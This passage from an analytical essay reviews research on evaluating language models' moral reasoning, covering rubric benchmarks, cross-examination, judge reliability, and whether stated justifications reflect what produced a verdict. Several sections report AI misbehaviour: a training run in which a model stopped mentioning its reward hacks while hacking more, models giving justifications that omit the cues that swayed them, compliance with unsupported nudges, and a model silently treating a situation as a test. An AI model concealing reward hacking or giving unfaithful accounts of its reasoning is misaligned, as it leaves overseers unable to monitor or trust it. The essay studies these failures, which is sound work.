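However, easier criteria would raise scores even if they were no better. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the two models reason about moral dilemmas almost equally well, or a fluent answer is nearly enough to meet the new criteria. The experts' deliberately weaker answers can be used to test this. If the rewritten criteria still distinguish them from the good answers, the high scores are meaningful.

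A human baseline would also help because without one, as Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get. The experts' good answers are close to such a baseline, but their average score of 0.53 is ambiguous. If it means 53% of the available weight, the experts did about as well as the average thinking trace. But the paper's formula gives each criterion +1 or −1, so scores run from −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.53 corresponds to about 77%, well above the average trace.

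A model's ranking can also depend on whether its thinking trace or its written answer is graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces scored lowest for logical process in MoReBench, but its written answers ranked first among the 13 models that Zhu and Lazar scored. For closed models such as Gemini, the available trace is usually a generated summary, which may leave out points the model considered.

Neither side of this dispute tests whether a model notices a moral problem that nobody has pointed out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests for relying on prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and for rarely checking whether a model realises it needs more information. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on structured dilemmas and still fail in messier settings.

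### Cross-examining the model

Henselmans and colleagues tested whether nine models could defend whatever verdicts they reached on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Their protocol has four phases and doesn't use a checklist.

1. The model answers the dilemma. The researchers separate the reasoning it writes before the verdict from the justification it presents afterwards, and put each through the remaining phases.
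2. A judge model identifies the type of argument and adapts that type's standard critical questions to the case.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score the defence.

The types come from a catalogue of common argument patterns by the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues. It includes arguments from consequences, from analogy and from an established rule. If a model argues that Alice should go in because human life matters most, a critical question might be whether waiting for the fire brigade would protect life better. Both the question and a falsification certificate target a specific way for an argument to fail, but only the certificate establishes that it does, so someone has to judge the reply to the question.

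The judges consider whether the claims in a defence are acceptable, relevant and together sufficient to support the conclusion. They mark each criterion as not met, partly met or fully met, which the researchers convert to 0, 0.5 and 1. They also score the defence as a whole. Two judges each scored all 3,389 defences.

Average scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. Only 18.2% of the sets of scores included a failing mark, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two thirds of the failures. Their claims were mostly reasonable and relevant but together did not give enough support, and low-scoring defences contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". Models rarely contradicted or abandoned their original position outright (2.1% of cases).

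Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't separate warranted qualifications from evasive ones when a model qualifies its position under questioning. For example, if a question reveals that Alice would block the only staircase, she probably shouldn't go in, and a good reasoner would say so.

They conclude that the results count against a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, on which a model that imitates moral reasoning would be unable to defend its steps when challenged. That inference seems too quick. Training data contain many examples of people defending moral arguments, so a good imitation could include the defence. A useful control would have each model defend the opposite of its verdict. If it scored just as well, the protocol would be measuring skill in debate. Being able to defend a verdict also doesn't make the verdict stable. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans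 (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found that none of nine models gave coherent verdicts across three simulated deployments.

The comparison between reasoning and justification covers eight models and leaves out GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is encrypted. All eight defended the reasoning they wrote before the verdict better than the justification they gave after it. The differences are small, at most about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the procedure may explain part of them. To question a model about its reasoning, the researchers had to paste the reasoning back into the conversation, so the model could consult both texts, whereas it had only the justification when defending its justification.

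The main type of argument differed between a model's reasoning and its justification in at least 20% of dilemmas for every model, and in 42% for Llama 3.3. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their arguments into a form that is easier to defend briefly. If so, anyone who reads only the justifications will overestimate how often models reason from consequences. Some of the mismatch could be noise, though, because a single judge picked one main type for each text, and a text that appeals to both values and consequences could be given either label. Classifying every text twice would show how often the label changes for the same text.

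### How reliable are the judges?

MoReBench tested its candidate judges against experts, who marked answers from three models on 100 dilemmas. The best judge, GPT-5 at high effort, reached a macro-F1 of 77.46, where a coin toss scores about 50. This is its score in the worst of five categories, so it probably does somewhat better overall. MoReBench used GPT-oss-120b for the main results because it scored 76.29 and cost $1.91 to run on the test, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

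If half the criteria are met and the judge errs equally in both directions, a score of 77 means that about 23% of its marks are wrong, or five on a typical list of 23 criteria. Over hundreds of dilemmas such errors largely average out, but they also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5. The experts' agreement with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75) corresponds, under the same assumption, to different marks on about one criterion in eight, so some of the judge's apparent errors are on criteria where experts disagree.

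A judge's errors matter more when it supplies the reward for training. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) trains models on MoReBench's criteria with a cheaper judge that imitates GPT-5. This judge agrees with GPT-5 87.07% of the time on the public dilemmas but only 69.21% on those that specify a moral theory. These figures don't account for GPT-5's own disagreements with experts. GRPO would reinforce whatever such a judge wrongly accepts, just as it does when a faulty program supplies the reward.

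In the cross-examination study, the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and a person settled the rest. Most defences pass, so the judges would often agree by chance. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree 70% of the time. The judges disagreed most about defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, where they differed on about three in ten. Claude failed its own defences about as often as GPT-5.4 failed them, so simple self-preference is unlikely to explain Claude's results.

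Judges who agree may still share a blind spot, and there is good evidence of one. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one moral judgment each, with an image, a short scenario and a model's explanation. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a critical step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Readers noticed 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details but only 39.4% of the omissions, and reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

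Readers who agreed more with a verdict tended to trust its explanation more (a correlation of 0.82). Those who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as the 3.23 for sound explanations, while those who noticed one gave 1.99. A confident tone made errors harder to spot but didn't change trust. The study doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Even so, a reader's trust in an explanation is poor evidence that it is complete.

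Six models given the same task also found omissions hardest, and their success depended on the prompt.

| Judge | Omissions noticed | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 39.4% | 15.5% | 24 points |
| Model, general question | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Model, prompt listing the error types | 79% | 20% | 59 points |
| Model, prompt targeting omissions | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

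Telling a judge what kinds of error to look for helps, but telling it to look for omissions makes it report far too many. This matters because omissions were also the most common error in model explanations that the researchers had not edited, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of them. When a proof certificate leaves out a defeated rule, the solver can detect the omission because a required field is blank, but prose has no required fields to check.

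Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models could recognise a wrong explanation for a right answer, using general, medical and financial questions rather than moral ones. Each model wrote a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, then judged whether the explanation supported the answer. Agreement between the two steps averaged 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, so newer models are not necessarily better at judging their own explanations.

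A model may score low because it fails to see the flaw, or because the explanation it was supposed to make flawed is actually sound, in which case approving it is correct. An outside check of the explanations would show which happened. High agreement doesn't prove good judgment either. In the same study, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that clinicians had identified.

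### Judgments outside a solver's reach

Although these judges make errors, they can assess things that a solver has to take as given. A judge who asks whether a claim is acceptable can object to an invented principle such as "Doctors must always give life-saving treatment", which a theorem prover might accept. A judge with a checklist can also give credit for reasoning that includes the risk of Alice becoming a second casualty, whereas a solver could use that fact only if someone had put it into the rule world. An expert can also recognise good reasoning for either of two opposite verdicts.

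Experts and other models can't judge moral dilemmas with the certainty that a solver gives about encoded rules. The standard itself is open to dispute, and the same moral answers averaged 70.9 or 89.3 depending on the wording of the criteria. More judges would reduce random error but not this kind of disagreement.

Solvers could still help measure how accurate the judges are. A researcher could write out rule worlds as ordinary prose, add arguments with known faults, and count how often a judge misses a defeated rule or an omitted premise. Including sound arguments would show how often the judge finds faults that aren't there. This would measure the judge's error rate on the part of moral reasoning that has right answers, but not whether it can tell an acceptable principle from an unacceptable one.

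## Whether the stated justification produced the verdict

Solvers and judges assess the argument a model writes, but that argument may have played no part in the verdict. Each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. If a model begins its archive certificate with "verdict: PERMITTED" and then writes "deciding rule: r2", the second line can't have caused the first. The certificate could still be accurate, because the model may have compared r1 with r2 internally before it wrote anything. Or the model may have reacted to the word "emergency" and added the certificate afterwards.

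Asking a model for its reasoning first doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the verdict, because the model can compute its answer before writing its first sentence. Henselmans and colleagues also compared models' reasoning with their later justifications and found that the two often use different types of argument.

Researchers can test whether the justification produced the verdict by changing something that should make no difference, such as the colour of Alice's coat. If the verdict changes and the justification never mentions the coat, the justification has left out a cause. Researchers can also change something the justification relies on, such as the priority, and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Finally, they can examine and alter the model's internal activity.

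In an early demonstration, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the pattern.

### Nudges without reasons

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models by placing a note before each question that endorsed one of its two answers. Some notes said that experts favoured the answer, and others that most respondents had chosen it. The wording was weak, medium or strong, and no note gave a reason. The 1,000 factual questions came from the tests TruthfulQA and MMLU, and the 2,000 moral questions came from ETHICS, whose labels served as the right answers. Combining every type of note with three sets of instructions produced 972,000 responses.

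The table shows average results for strong notes when the models answered without written reasoning.

| Questions | Right before any note | Right answers dropped after a misleading note | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

Models followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones on factual questions, but followed both equally often on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good pressure from bad in moral matters.

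With two possible answers, guessing would also achieve about 50.3%, which suggests a simpler explanation. Both kinds of note oppose the model's first answer, and only the label determines whether a change counts as a correction or a mistake. If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, the two rates will be equal however the models respond to notes. GPT-4o matched the moral labels 48.6% of the time, but it kept 87% of its "right" answers after a strong misleading note, so it was not answering at random. It may have favoured one letter, or something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted the questions to two options.

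The written reasoning is more relevant to faithfulness. In one condition, models had to reason in one or two short sentences before answering. Kim and Flanigan sampled 500 of these traces from cases where a model had abandoned a correct answer, 125 for each combination of question type and note type. GPT-4o-mini sorted them into four categories using a decision tree that the researchers had developed on 30 other traces, and the researchers report no human check of the final classification.

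| Category | What the trace contains | Moral | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning | An argument about the question that uses the note as a premise | 81.6% | 62.8% |
| Reason-answer dissociation | Correct reasoning, then the opposite answer | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Premise distortion | A misstatement of the question's content | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Blind surrender | No reason except the note | 0.8% | 1.2% |

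In one factual trace, the model writes that turning up the volume changes a sound wave's amplitude, not its frequency, and concludes that option B is wrong. It then answers B, so the written reasoning didn't determine the answer. In a moral trace, after a note about what most respondents had chosen, the model writes that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted, and that this suggests it is morally acceptable. This reasoning does lead to the answer, but it presents popularity as a fact about working life and doesn't mention the note.

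Flawed reasoning was the largest category for factual questions too, so the two domains differ in degree. The classification may exaggerate the difference, because a trace counts as dissociation only if it reaches the correct conclusion, which is easier to recognise for a question about sound waves than for a moral question with a doubtful label. Blind surrender, the most transparent kind of failure, hardly ever occurred, but the prompt included an instruction to ignore "irrelevant social noise", which would have discouraged models from mentioning the note.

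Models that wrote out their reasoning still abandoned 50.7% of their right moral answers after misleading notes, and corrected 51.0% of their wrong ones after helpful notes. Kim and Flanigan also let GPT-4o reason at length on some questions, to test whether the two-sentence limit was responsible. It then abandoned 56% of its right moral answers after notes citing experts, compared with 32% under the limit and 10% without reasoning.

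In a rule world, a solver would catch most of these failures. It would reject a certificate that names r2 as the deciding rule for FORBIDDEN, or one that cites popular opinion, which isn't among the archive's rules. It would not catch a model that switches to the right answer, PERMITTED, because a note says experts favour it, and then writes a perfect certificate. Kim and Flanigan classified only traces that followed misleading notes, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

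### The same dilemma told differently

An expert's endorsement is at least weak evidence, so a model that follows one isn't always making a mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, also tested changes that add no evidence. They collected 2,939 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was to blame (the narrator, the other party, both or neither) or gave no verdict, and explained their choice. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

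They separately changed the instructions to the model, using 100 of the original texts.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small details, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Point of view, such as third person for first | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
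| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

The last three rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Their sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it contained unusually many cases in which both parties or neither party was at fault. Those verdicts are the least stable. For the last row, another model also had to translate free-form advice into a verdict, and human annotators given the same task agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

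Irrelevant details probably have a small effect on models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after small edits as noise, because models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of dilemmas when nothing changed. But the 8.3% includes any disagreement among three runs, whereas the 7.5% includes only new verdicts that differed from the majority of three, which should happen less often by chance. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits, although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of dilemmas.

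In one dispute, the narrator questions his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and ends by asking whether he was wrong. When the ending was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Claude's explanation described him as "paternalistic", and Qwen's as "judgmental and unsupportive". But he treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, so reasons that mention only his treatment of her can't explain the switch. It may be reasonable to think worse of him for showing no doubt, but a complete explanation would then mention that.

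Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that explanations are rationalisations shaped by the verdict. Their large-scale evidence is thin. They measured the balance between confident words like "clearly" and hedges like "perhaps", and the biggest shift was less than one word per thousand. An honest explanation should also change when the verdict does. The order of the reply is stronger evidence, because the standard format put the verdict first, so the explanation could not have influenced it. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, but just moving the instructions changed almost as many, so the effect may have little to do with the content of the explanation.

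Longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more stable. Four models that reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed, compared with roughly 22% to 28% for the ordinary models. In the three models with readable traces, 45.8% of traces included some rechecking of the conclusion, mostly in particular dilemmas. A model gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 37.9% of the cases where it rechecked every time, compared with 76.2% of the cases where it never rechecked.

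Rechecking seems to be mainly a sign that a dilemma is close, and may not itself make the verdict unstable. It also didn't settle the close cases. QwQ-32B rechecked often and was the least stable of the four models, going back and forth between alternatives without arriving at a consistent standard. In a rule world, a model can recheck its answer by looking up which rule has priority, but a quarrel about tea contains nothing comparable to check against.

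### When training penalises the written reasoning

Training can also change what a model's written reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

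During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run and not part of any production model.

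The 61% fall in vocabulary is larger than the fall in the share of hacks mentioned in the reasoning. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The reasoning would have mentioned about 80 of those, down from 89, and omitted about 46, up from 11. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest drop in hacks while the unmentioned ones quadrupled.

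A reward for proof certificates doesn't carry quite the same risk, because a certificate is a checked output and not the model's working notes. Under Google's penalty, the model could avoid a loss by leaving something out, but an archive certificate that leaves out r1 is wrong and earns no reward. However, the reward encourages the model to write "r2 defeats r1" whether or not it reached PERMITTED that way. After such training, a valid certificate is still good evidence about the case but poor evidence about how the model decided it.

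The risk is closer to Google's when the reward covers the reasoning itself, as in the experiments that reward each step a prover accepts. Suppose a model writes "this mentions an emergency, so probably PERMITTED". A step checker would reject that sentence. The model can then earn the same higher reward by giving up the cue or by still using it without saying so, as long as the steps it writes are valid.

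A reward that depends only on the certificate still affects the notes before it, since GRPO reinforces every token in a successful output. But it doesn't directly favor notes that omit the cue, as long as notes that mention it lead to valid certificates just as often. To test this, researchers could plant a cue in the training cases and train two models, one rewarded only for its certificates and one whose notes the checker also grades. They would compare how often each model uses the cue with how often its notes mention it.

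### What paired edits add

Paired edits are a good way to measure whether a model uses a cue. The justification "r2 defeats r1" implies that the verdict should change if we remove the priority and stay the same if we make Alice's coat green. If the model still answers PERMITTED without the priority, it wasn't relying on that priority, however good its original certificate was. The model should judge each version in a separate conversation, unlike in Zhang's change records, where it sees both versions together. Researchers also need to repeat the unedited case, because a model that departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time will appear to react to about 5% of irrelevant edits.

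Passing the test shows that a model's verdicts depend on the right features of the case, but they may still not depend on the justification it writes. One internal process could derive the verdict from the rules while another fills in the certificate, and both would respond correctly when the priority is removed. The certificate would then describe the first process accurately only if the two happened to work the same way.

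The model might also have learned a better shortcut, such as "answer PERMITTED if the text contains r2 > r1 and a rescue". This shortcut would still give the right verdict after the edits to the coat, the rescue and the priority, but it would fail if a new rule r3 outranked r2. More varied edits can rule out more shortcuts, but they can't distinguish between two processes that give the same outputs on every edit, so paired edits remain behavioural evidence.

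### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes separate such processes by changing the model's internal activity without changing the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a preliminary example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before each question suggested that the user meant harm. The researchers traced the errors to features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with particular concepts. Features for harm and refusal together weakened the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

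This is causal evidence, because the questions stayed the same and only the feature changed. A similar test on the archive would suppress a feature that represents r2's priority over r1. If the verdict changed to CONFLICT_UNRESOLVED, the priority probably helped to produce PERMITTED. If suppressing a feature for "emergency" changed the verdict, the result would be harder to interpret, because the rescue also makes r2 apply. The test would also depend on finding the right features, and a feature that represents priority in short archive cases might not do so in a long statute.

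*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe a language model's internal state in text and a second to reconstruct the state from that description. More accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

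These descriptions are also stated explanations, and the training doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Even an accurate description shows only what information is present. A model could represent "r2 outranks r1" internally because it is about to write the certificate, yet have chosen PERMITTED because of the word "emergency". To find out whether the model used the priority, someone would have to alter that representation and check whether the verdict changes.

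The need for such methods is growing, because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A model may not need written reasoning for a case as small as the archive's. Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

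Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools can reveal a consideration that the model left out of its justification, and interventions can show that a feature affects a verdict. Neither method can yet certify that a justification names everything that produced the verdict, whereas a solver can certify that the verdict follows from the rules.
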